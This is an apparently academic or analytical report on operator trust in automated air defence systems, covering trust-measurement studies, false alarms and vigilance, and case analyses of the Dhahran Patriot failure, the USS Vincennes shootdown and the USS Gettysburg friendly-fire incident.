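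Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers, mainly infantry, at six events that ranged from a table-top exercise with 13 people to live firing. The equipment was armed drones and four-legged robots, so the study is relevant to air defence mainly for its method. The questionnaire included questions that asked soldiers to compare an AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as preventing fratricide and giving covering fire. The team then ran a factor analysis on data from three events, with 67 participants in all, to find groups of questions that people answered in a similar way.

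If the questionnaire had measured trust cleanly, answers to the favourable questions about trust should have moved together in the expected direction. Three of the four groups of questions made sense, covering whether the device followed the plan and functioned, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and suspected that confusing questions, some of which asked two things at once, partly caused the problem. A rise in a crew's trust score after an upgrade may therefore not mean that trust rose, unless the questionnaire has passed a similar test.

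Questionnaires given after a mission also miss changes in trust during it. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested 28 people, half of them military pilots and half with little or no flying experience. Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator, from which they also controlled four uncrewed aircraft. In each mission, they had to judge whether each of five tracks was a real target or a decoy. Software combined the sensor data into a confidence score from 0 to 100%, and under the rules, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack.

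Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet whenever they liked, and the rating panel blinked if 45 seconds passed without an entry. They could open the individual sensor readings to check the combined score. Scielzo and Lin also recorded how often participants followed the recommendations and gave them a 12-item trust questionnaire after each mission. They report that the live ratings were a useful indicator of trust.

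The design limits what we can conclude from the study about workload. In two of the four missions, the busy ones, participants also had to avoid hostile boats. According to the published schedule, the confidence score was accurate for seven of the ten tracks in the busy missions but only two of the ten in the quiet ones. A difference in trust between busy and quiet missions could therefore come from the software's accuracy rather than the workload. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, so their trust could respond to far more feedback than most real crews would get.

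Measuring trust by what operators do avoids the problem of asking them about their own attitudes, but simple counts of their behaviour can mislead. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and the operator has only two choices, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 80) | 75 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 5 | 16 |
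| Agreement with the aid | 80% | 80% |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 90 | 68 |

Both crews agree with the aid exactly as often as it is right, so their trust appears perfectly calibrated. However, Crew A can usually recognise bad advice, while Crew B accepts good and bad advice at the same rate. Crew B would make more correct decisions, 80 in total, if it accepted everything. An evaluation therefore has to measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, and it must include enough wrong advice to do so.

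Agreement with a machine's recommendation also does not prove reliance, because the operator may have reached the same conclusion alone. A tester can separate the two by recording the operator's own answer before showing the recommendation, though this takes time and changes the task. Records of how often operators open the underlying sensor data also help. Operators who rarely open it may be showing automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence. They may also have had no time to check, so testers need to consider checking rates together with the time available.

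Physiological signals could measure trust without interrupting the operator, but so far they need support from other measures. In the F-16 study, the simulator's metal shell caused heavy data loss from the wrist sensors. Scielzo and Lin could use only the pulse signal, from which they calculated heart-rate variability, which stress and workload also affect. Scielzo and Lin also describe a 2024 study in which Gibbs and colleagues built a preliminary model to classify trust from where operators looked. The model was trained on the operators' own trust ratings, so any weakness in those ratings also affects its results.

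In October 2023 Lushenko, of the US Army War College, ran a conjoint experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge hypothetical cases whose features vary, and the researcher estimates how much each feature changes their answers. This can reveal conditions that officers might not name if asked directly. Lushenko found that technical and operational considerations, among others, shaped the officers' trust in AI for strategic-level decisions. But the officers were considering deliberation at the top of the chain of command, so their answers do not predict what a fire control operator will do with only seconds to act on a recommendation.

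### Differences between stages

Trust could differ between the stages of an engagement because the machine performs some functions better than others, because errors have worse consequences at some stages, or because people treat information differently from advice. Experiments have mostly tested the difference between information and advice, and they have measured its effect on decisions more than on trust.

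In 1990 Crocoll and Coury compared types of aid in a simulated air defence task in which participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage. Some participants received status information about the aircraft, some received a recommended action, and some received both. All three types of aid helped about equally when they were right, but when they were wrong, participants who had received recommendations made worse decisions than those who had received only status information. One plausible reason is that operators with only status information still have to work out what to do, which gives them a chance to notice that something does not fit.

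Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) examined the same difference with imperfect aids. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units in a simulated command and control task, using aids that were right either 60% or 80% of the time. One aid organised the relevant information, and three others gave decision support, ranging from a list of possible pairings to a single best choice. Reliable automation shortened decision times. At 80% reliability, wrong advice reduced accuracy more with all three forms of decision support than with the information aid. At 60%, wrong output from either kind of aid harmed performance.

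The result at 80% is harder for designers to deal with, because an aid that is usually right gives people reason to depend on it and fewer chances to practise catching its errors. The experiment had a small sample, and its decision aids covered roughly levels 2 to 4 on the ten-step scale, so it did not test the step from consent to veto.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, performance improved while the automation worked and workload tended to fall, but operators had less situational awareness and performed worse after a failure. These harms were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In an air defence engagement, that is roughly the step from identifying a track to recommending what the crew should do about it.

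Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find it among licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic simulator, but Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested it. Air defence crews resemble plant operators in their training and teamwork but have much less time, so neither side's evidence applies directly to them.

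The USAARL study found that aviators' use of automation varied with the task. They were more likely to delegate dynamic subtasks such as resource management and tracking (both p < .001). Choosing to delegate had a stronger effect on whether they kept relying on the automation (coefficient of 0.309) than complying with it did (0.193). "Tracking" in tests of this kind usually means keeping a marker on a moving target by hand, so the finding should not be read as evidence that crews readily hand over the track stage of an engagement.

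Other claims about stages rest on reasoning. Peh holds that each function needs its own level of automation, and Johnson, Miller and colleagues argue that engagement decisions should become more automated when time is very short. Both positions are sensible, but neither is a finding about trust. The same is true of a distinction that *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* takes from earlier work, in which decision support requires users to judge case by case when to use the system, while delegation requires them to decide whether to trust it as a whole. For Patriot, this would mean that a crew in semi-automatic mode can adjust its trust from track to track, whereas a crew in automatic mode mostly decides whether to trust the system when it selects the mode.

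It is also only an inference that crews trust a machine more to detect an object than to choose a response. Comparing trust ratings from existing systems would not confirm this, because the machine may be better at detection. An experimenter would need to give trained crews an aid with the same error rate at each stage, measure trust and reliance separately, and vary how serious a mistake would be and how much time crews have to check. If the aid were a learned classifier instead of a scripted one, the experiment would also show whether the results from 1990 and 2007 still apply when the crew cannot inspect the rule behind the advice.

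## Detecting and tracking

Designers give machines the most freedom at the start of an engagement. Jones and colleagues, for instance, put all three of their find functions and track updating at level 10. Two reasons are the volume of data, since radar echoes arrive continuously, and the need for speed. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, quotes a press claim that an upgraded radar would let Patriot crews follow as many as 100 objects at a time. An operator who spent one second on each object would need 100 seconds to check them all, but the fastest engagement Jones and colleagues described lasts about 90 seconds.

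Later steps can catch false detections but not missed ones, so designers are only partly right when they also argue that those steps can catch errors made here. If the software reports a flock of birds as an aircraft, someone can still reject the track, but if it fails to report a real missile, there is no track to check. The low risk rating that Jones and colleagues gave initial detection is therefore right only for false detections, and missed detections should have a separate, higher rating.

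### What the crew still does

Crews, or engineers acting for them, set the detector's sensitivity and decide what it looks for. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, states that operators used the software to select which types of object Patriot would intercept. In the 1991 Gulf War they chose ballistic missiles.

The crew also checks that its sensors are working properly. A radar can lose coverage or accuracy because of a worn part, jamming or a software fault, and the crew has to notice the problem and decide whether to restart the radar, repair it or carry on.

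The tracks on the display do not always match the aircraft in the air. A false track follows noise or clutter. Duplicate tracks appear when software fails to recognise that two radars are reporting the same aircraft. If a jet flies at 250 metres per second and the two radars' clocks differ by two seconds, their reports will be 500 metres apart, and the software may keep both. The crew may then see a friendly aircraft with a second track nearby that does not answer IFF queries. The opposite error, merging two aircraft into one track, hides one of them. Operators resolve these errors by comparing speed, heading and history and by asking neighbouring units. They need to be more careful about deleting a track than about keeping one.

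Bertuccelli lists false targets, or "ghosting", among the problems of the Patriot console and notes that simulators did not train crews for them. The slides give little evidence of how often ghosting occurred, but even if it was rare, the training gap matters because a crew would first encounter a false track during real operations.

### False alarms and misses

Every detector has a threshold, which sets how strong or how target-like a signal must be before the software reports it. A low threshold catches faint targets along with more birds, rain and noise. A high one keeps the display clean and loses faint targets. Signal detection theory separates this choice from the detector's underlying ability, which it measures as

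d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance along the normal curve. A better radar raises d′, but moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged and reduces either misses or false alarms while increasing the other.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with this trade-off, in which participants looked for naval mines in sonar images. Their simulated aid had a d′ of about 2 and was right in 83% of images at both settings. The last two rows below are calculated from its error rates.

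| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, when there is no target | 12% | 24% |
| Misses, when there is a target | 22% | 10% |
| Share of alerts that are real, if half of all cases contain a target | 87% | 79% |
| Share of alerts that are real, if 1 case in 100 does | 6% | 4% |

Half of the images in the experiment contained a mine, so most of the aid's alerts were correct. If only one image in 100 had contained a mine, about 19 out of 20 alerts from the same aid would have been false. Attacks on a battery in peacetime are far rarer than that. Designers usually accept the false alarms because a miss does more harm, a policy that *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach.

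False alarms and misses affect operators differently, at least in theory. Frequent false alarms weaken compliance, so operators respond to alerts late or ignore them (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses make operators stop trusting the system when it gives no alert, so they keep checking the raw data and neglect their other work.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this division on 32 students, who steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two had aids that were wrong in 32 of 80 trials, one only through false alarms and the other only through misses. On the gauge task, d′ was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the aid that missed failures and 2.04 with the aid that gave false alarms. Students with the false-alarm aid did worse than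 students with no aid.

As predicted, misses made students less willing to rely on the aid's silence. When the aid that missed failures was correctly silent, students agreed with it 82% of the time, compared with 92% for the false-alarm aid. But students with the false-alarm aid also steered worse than those with the perfect aid when no alarm had sounded, although its silence was never wrong and they knew which kind of error to expect. They seem to have lost confidence in the whole device. An error rate of 40% is extreme, and no lives were at stake, so the size of these effects may not carry over to an air defence battery.

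It is uncertain whether crews under threat react the same way. Bertuccelli observes that Patriot crews apparently kept trusting the system despite ghosting, and conjectures that they weighed the loss of a friendly aircrew against thousands of deaths from a missile that got through. Results outside defence also vary. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, an experiment published in March 2026, participants ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability. Some earlier driving studies found similar compliance across different false alarm rates.

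One easy measure is to tell operators how the detector is set. Knocton and colleagues told half of their 70 students the aid's false alarm rate. Those students trusted the aid more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed steady when the setting changed, while the uninformed students reported mines more readily at the low threshold. But neither knowing the rate nor using the aid improved students' ability to tell mines from rocks. After practice, they were right 84% of the time without the aid and 81% or 82% with it.

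### Small drones among birds and clutter

Small drones make it harder to choose a threshold. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) notes that small drones return radar echoes much like those of birds, so a threshold high enough to exclude birds would exclude drones too. Engineers therefore train software on further features, such as the micro-Doppler signature, which is the small frequency shifts that moving parts like rotors add to an echo.

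Clutter is a second obstacle. *μDopplerTag* (2026) reports that the background can scatter more radar energy than a drone does, and that filters meant to keep only moving objects also remove hovering drones. Its neural network recognises drones carrying tags that are designed to make their echoes stronger and identifiable. This may help a crew recognise cooperating drones, but it does not show how well the network would recognise drones without tags.

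*Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) uses microphones, which need no line of sight but also pick up wind and background noise. The paper warns that the numbers inside a deep learning model have no physical meaning, which is a usual drawback of learned classifiers.

The most informative error figures come from a related problem. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes cameras that protect birds of prey near wind turbines by detecting tiny flying objects. An older image-processing method found 59.3% of the objects. Learned detection found 62.4%, but its main benefit was far fewer false detections. The software that then separated birds from other objects had a false-positive rate of only 1.1% and a false-negative rate of 0.7%, though paragliders raised the false-positive rate.

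The detector missed more than a third of the objects before classification began, so a buyer shown only the classification figures would wrongly think the system nearly perfect. Tracking can recover some of the missed objects, because each object appears in many images. If misses were independent, three images would raise the chance of at least one detection from 62% to about 95%. But the distance or haze that hides an object in one image usually hides it in the next, so the gain will be smaller. Anyone judging a drone detector should ask for its miss rate over a whole approach, at stated ranges and in stated weather, with birds present.

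### Watching for something that rarely comes

Cleaner displays leave operators with less to do, and people are poor at watching for rare events. At the Royal Air Force's request, Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a simulated radar display for occasional signals. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour watch. Later work found that the decline starts earlier. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* gives 15 minutes as typical and eight minutes for very demanding tasks.

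People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, a 2021 experiment, people who saw frequent targets missed 29% of them at first and about 17% later, while those who saw rare targets missed 40% at first and up to 76% by the end. Each short block contained only two rare targets, so the figure for any one block is rough, but the gap between the groups grew steadily.

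*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on why people detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced it. Commanders can schedule breaks even though researchers still dispute the cause of the decline. Watchers may become worse at telling targets from background, become more reluctant to report doubtful targets, or stop attending for short periods.

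Hancock has argued that the decline in vigilance arises largely because laboratory experimenters impose a dull monitoring task on people with no stake in it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a September 2025 review, counters this with studies that found similar failures in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring.

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 active-duty service members searched sonar images at intervals over about 24 hours awake. With an imperfect aid that circled possible targets, they found 79% of the main targets when rested and 78% at the end, but their trust in the aid fell and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Rested participants also found 79% without the aid. Nobody did the task tired and unaided, so the result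 does not show that the aid protected them from fatigue. The findings suggest that a battery should rely less on a tired operator's stated certainty than on a rested one's, even while the tired operator's hit rate looks normal.

Reliable automation makes this problem worse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites earlier research in which people caught fewer of a machine's failures when the machine was highly reliable. Even when it was unreliable, they detected errors less well than when they did the task by hand.

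### The Dhahran failure of 25 February 1991

Crews can notice a target only if it appears on the display. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a Patriot battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. No Patriots were fired, and the attack also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

To identify a Scud missile, Patriot's radar first searched widely and detected an object. The software then used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where a Scud should appear next, an area called the range gate. It processed only echoes from inside the gate, and if it found an object there, it confirmed the object as a Scud.

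The calculation depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The 24-bit registers cut the number short, making it too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰). Over 100 hours the error becomes:

- Error per tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds
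- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total error: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO published the resulting shifts in metres. The last column is a linear extrapolation from the 20% shift that Israeli users had measured after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
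| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Tracking failed at a shift of 50%, so the battery had passed that limit about 80 hours before the attack. The 687-metre shift corresponds to a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres, which would still put the missile far outside the gate.

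The rounding error alone should have been harmless, as Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, pointed out in July 1992. Tracking uses the time between two radar pulses, t₁ and t₂. If both times are slightly short, the difference is too:

(t₂ − t₁) × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

That is wrong by only a millionth of a short interval. But when programmers adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion routine and did not insert it everywhere it was needed. The software then subtracted a rough time from an accurate one:

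t₂ − t₁ × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + t₁ × 2⁻²⁰

The extra term grows with the total running time. An incomplete improvement had turned a harmless flaw into a dangerous one.

People had two weeks to prevent the failure. The Army's Patriot Project Office received the Israeli measurements on 11 February. Officials considered them untypical because they assumed that other users did not run the system for eight hours or more. They did not work out when tracking would fail. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock and removed the error. It is uncertain whether an interceptor would then have destroyed the Scud, since critics dispute Patriot's success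 rate in that war.

This was a silent failure, in which a machine stops doing its job and the display gives the crew no reason to doubt it. GAO describes no warning of the drift. With the Scud outside the gate, the software had no confirmed target to display, and a display without targets looks the same whether the sky is empty or the radar is processing the wrong part of it. More alertness would have helped little, and neither a rule requiring human consent nor a veto would have helped, because the crew had no recommendation to approve or stop.

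### What a crew needs in order to trust the picture

A crew needs indicators that show whether detection is working, beyond whether the equipment has power. At Dhahran, a counter of hours since the last restart, with an alarm at a tested limit, would have been enough to warn the crew. A more general indicator is the gap between where the software predicts known aircraft will appear and where the radar finds them. If that gap grows steadily, the system is drifting, whatever the cause. Engineers can also feed in artificial targets at irregular times. If these pass through the same calculations as real echoes, they test the software and also give operators something to find and feedback on whether they found it. Recorders help the people who maintain the system. Patriot had none built in, and US commanders declined to attach portable ones for fear of causing a shutdown. Israeli units did use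 them, and the recordings revealed the drift.

Crews also need to know the machine's limits in a form they can act on, such as "restart at least every eight hours". A warning about "very long run times" leaves them to guess when to restart. Restarting Patriot three times a day would have interrupted coverage for at most four and a half minutes in total, and neighbouring batteries could have planned around the gaps. Crews using a learned drone detector need to know the ranges, weather and bird activity in which engineers tested it, and its miss and false alarm rates at the current threshold. These limits need retesting after every update, and updates can be frequent. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict.

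The crew still needs a sensor that does not share the first one's faults, such as a camera, a microphone or a radar with different software. A second display fed by the same tracks adds nothing, and another Patriot radar with the same software and the same hours of running would have drifted by the same amount. If one sensor misses 10% of targets and another 20%, and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only 2% of targets. Fog, terrain or a shared data link can make them fail together, so testers have to measure how often both miss. When sensors disagree, a report from just one should start a further search, even if the main display shows nothing, because no later step can recover an object that the crew has dismissed.

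## Identifying what the track is

Once a track is on the display, someone has to decide whose aircraft it is, and radar alone rarely shows that. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes had one of the most advanced radars at sea, but its operators could not use it to tell how large an aircraft was. Crews therefore infer identity from indirect evidence, most of which could come from a friendly, neutral or hostile aircraft. Mistakes are serious because the label tends to go unquestioned at later stages, as happened with the tracks that Patriot misclassified in 2003.

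### The evidence for an identity

Much of what the public knows about this evidence comes from investigations of fatal mistakes. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) gives the most detailed account. Rear Admiral Fogarty led the US military's inquiry into how the Vincennes came to shoot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf.

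IFF provides the most direct evidence. When the crew's interrogator sends a query, the aircraft's transponder can reply in several modes. In 1988, Modes I, II and IV were for military aircraft. Mode III was the civilian mode, but military aircraft could use it too, so Fogarty called it the least reliable. He also concluded that IFF codes cannot determine whether to engage. The current military Mode 5 is encrypted, so a valid reply is strong evidence of a friend. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because transponders fail and civilian aircraft have no military modes.

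Flight profile means height, speed and heading, and how they change. Speed often doesn't distinguish an airliner from a fighter. The Airbus in the Vincennes case would normally climb at 350 to 370 knots, while Iranian F-14 fighters on patrol flew at 350 to 400. Fogarty considered height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was harmless, and thought crews were unlikely to see anything above 25,000 feet as a threat. But a low aircraft may be an airliner that has just taken off.

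Flying inside a commercial air corridor is only limited evidence that an aircraft is civilian. Eighteen commercial routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable water, so an aircraft at a random point had about an even chance of being inside one. Iranian and Iraqi military aircraft also sometimes flew along these routes.

A crew can also listen for emissions, since the signal from an aircraft's radar may reveal its type. But an F-14 could fly with its radar off, and none of the three American warships involved detected any signal from the Airbus's weather radar. Radio challenges can also be inconclusive, because a pilot who does not answer may be hostile or may be talking to air traffic control on another frequency. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners,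 so the crews had little chance to learn how airliners behave when challenged.

Other units supply the remaining evidence through data links, which carry tracks and labels between ships, aircraft and headquarters. These reports give a crew a wider view, but units can also repeat one unit's guess until it looks like agreement, and a label that a crew receives from another unit may be one it sent out itself.

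Software matches radar detections, IFF replies and other units' reports to a single track and gives the track a number. Either software rules or an operator then assigns the track an identity. On the Vincennes, people assigned the identities. Admiral Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis, the ship's combat system, as able to identify an aircraft's type. A learned classifier can now suggest a type with a probability, but it uses the same kinds of input, so faults in them affect its suggestions too.

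Besides reading the label, the crew can check the track's current height and speed, query the transponder again, and ask who entered the identity and what measurement it was based on. It can also ask the crew of another ship with its own radar how they would identify the track. If a friendly fighter is near enough, its pilot can look at the aircraft. Fogarty regarded visual identification as the only positive means of telling a friendly or commercial aircraft from a hostile one, but the United States had too few aircraft in the Gulf to provide it continuously.

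### How much a "hostile" label is worth

In a hypothetical example, a battery tracks 1,000 aircraft, of which 5 are hostile and 995 are friendly. A classifier catches 98% of the hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1% of the friendly ones. On average, it labels 4.9 aircraft "hostile" correctly and 9.95 wrongly, so only about a third of its "hostile" labels are right. An operator who has heard that the classifier is "about 99% accurate" could easily assume that a "hostile" label is 99% certain to be right.

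Now the crew adds an IFF check that is independent of the classifier. It fails to identify 5% of friendly aircraft, and no hostile aircraft gives a valid reply. This removes 95% of the wrong "hostile" labels, leaving about 0.5 wrong labels and 4.9 correct ones. A "hostile" label with no valid IFF reply is then correct about 91% of the time.

If the interrogator is broken, it receives no replies, so the check catches none of the wrong labels and the figure falls back to a third. The operator sees the same thing as before, a "hostile" label and no reply. Two other cases fall between these extremes.

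| Situation | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.9 | 9.95 | 33% |
| Independent IFF check, working | 4.9 | 0.50 | 91% |
| IFF check, but half of the wrongly flagged aircraft have silent transponders | 4.9 | 4.98 | 50% |
| Interrogator broken a tenth of the time, without the crew's knowledge | 4.9 | 1.44 | 77% |
| Interrogator broken | 4.9 | 9.95 | 33% |

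The 50% case can arise when the classifier already uses the missing IFF reply as an input. It will then tend to flag friendly aircraft with faulty transponders, and an operator who treats the missing reply as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice. In the 77% case, about two thirds of the remaining errors occur during the tenth of the time when the interrogator is down. A crew that knew it was down could avoid many of these errors by requiring other evidence.

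Bayes' rule gives the same results and shows why some evidence is worthless:

odds of hostile after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if hostile) / P(evidence if friendly)

The odds that the track is hostile start at 5 to 995. The classifier's label multiplies them by 0.98/0.01 = 98, which gives 98 to 199, or a probability of 33%. A missing reply to a working interrogator multiplies the odds by 1/0.05 = 20, which raises the probability to 91%. If the interrogator is broken, the multiplier is 1/1 and the odds stay the same. They also stay the same after anything a friendly aircraft would do as often as a hostile one, however many such observations a crew collects. A crew can multiply the factors together only if the sources err independently.

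A "hostile" label is also more likely to be right when more of the aircraft are hostile. If 50 of the 1,000 aircraft were hostile, 84% of the classifier's "hostile" labels would be right without any IFF check. A crew under attack therefore has good reason to take a "hostile" label more seriously, provided that the attack is real and as large as the crew believes.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off on a regular flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both civilian and military aircraft. Two missiles hit the Airbus seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

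The airliner replied to IFF in Mode III, as it should have, from take-off until the missiles hit. An operator first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor checked the timetable but did not find the flight. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) attributes this partly to the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's 27-minute delay.

Then the identification supervisor saw a military reply, Mode II code 1100, which the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's track on his console, but the separate IFF unit did not follow a selected track automatically. It kept accepting replies from around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced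 a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large display. The main combat system, which stored an IFF reply only after matching it to a track, never held a Mode II reply from the airliner.

Most of the other evidence fitted both explanations. The table compares what Fogarty established with what a crew would expect under each explanation.

| Evidence | If an attacking F-14 | If an airliner bound for Dubai |
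|---|---|---|
| Took off from Bandar Abbas | Expected | Expected |
| Flew towards the ship | Expected | Expected, as the ship was about a mile from the corridor's centreline |
| Speed of about 380 knots | Plausible | Plausible |
| No answer to warnings | Expected | Plausible, as the pilot was busy with air traffic control |
| No radar emissions detected | Plausible, with its radar off | Plausible, as no ship detected the weather radar |
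| Between 3 and 4 miles off the centreline | Plausible | Unusual in the crew's experience, but well inside a corridor 20 miles wide |
| Replied only in Mode III | Possible | Expected |
| Climbed steadily | Unlikely | Expected |

The IFF mode and the climb were the best evidence for telling the airliner from a fighter, and the crew got both wrong. The combat system recorded the airliner climbing from 11,230 feet at 16 nautical miles away to 12,370 feet at 12 miles and 12,950 feet at 10 miles. Meanwhile, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information reported that it was descending. Crowe estimated that the captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report.

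Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Navy medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or might have misread his screen.

Cox offers a different explanation. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the system had reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he was given the jet's data instead of the airliner's. Fogarty's inquiry found no mix-up of track numbers on the data link, but its timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 and finding a contact 110 miles away at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 or 450 knots that several of the crew remembered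 for the airliner, which never flew that fast. The timeline gives only one height for this contact, so it cannot confirm that it was descending. Cox's explanation is plausible but unproven.

The crew's memories don't settle the matter either. Several men remembered the airliner being at 7,800 feet at or before impact. It did pass through that height, but as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

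The crew misread correct data from the combat system, and the design of the controls and displays contributed. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on that system alone. The IFF unit did not follow the selected track, and the large display that the captain watched could not show height. Fogarty recommended looking into a fix for the IFF unit and an option to show height on the display. Crowe wanted the display to show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

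The captain also had less independent confirmation than he seemed to have. His air warfare officer treated the reports of the identification supervisor and the petty officer as two sources, although the petty officer had become convinced after hearing the supervisor's report. The air warfare officer also passed on the report of a descent without looking at the read-out in front of him. The task force commander, who agreed to the engagement, had no usable real-time link and depended on reports from the Vincennes. The agreement among these people came largely from a single stray signal.

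The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had its own radar, and its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. According to Cox, the Sides's captain assumed that the Vincennes had the better picture and did not pass on his assessment. In the Vincennes's control room, one man jumped up and said it was a "possible" commercial aircraft. The Vincennes's captain raised his hand to show that he had heard, but the aircraft was still labelled an F-14.

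Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. General Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also argued that without the F-14 label the captain would probably have done the same, because the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and proof to the contrary never came. If Crowe was right, the initial "assumed hostile" label contributed much to the decision to fire, because it left the crew looking for proof that the contact was not hostile, which an airliner could hardly supply in four minutes. However, the captain did put off firing at 20 miles because the ship had detected no F-14 radar. An accurate report of the climb might have given him a second reason to wait.

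### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Vincennes crew had good data and failed to use them, whereas the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, had much poorer data and did not know how poor they were. Early on 22 December 2024 local time (21 December GMT), the Gettysburg was in the Red Sea, defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. It fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. One hit a jet after its crew of two had ejected, and both survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet.

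The Navy released a redacted investigation a year later. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members did not challenge the captain strongly enough. Press accounts of the report also describe the equipment faults and the sequence of events.

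The ship had four main ways to recognise the jets, and all of them had problems, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes:

- IFF had failed intermittently throughout the deployment. It sometimes displayed out-of-date information, omitted Mode 5 replies or failed to match replies with the radar tracks that ships share.
- Link 16, the data network through which friendly aircraft report their own positions, had noticeably degraded over several weeks.
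- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
- The early-warning aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar.

All of these sources were unreliable within the same few hours that night, although in principle they were separate and could check one another. The Navy also found that the IFF software problem was not limited to cruisers, so another ship's query might have been affected by the same fault.

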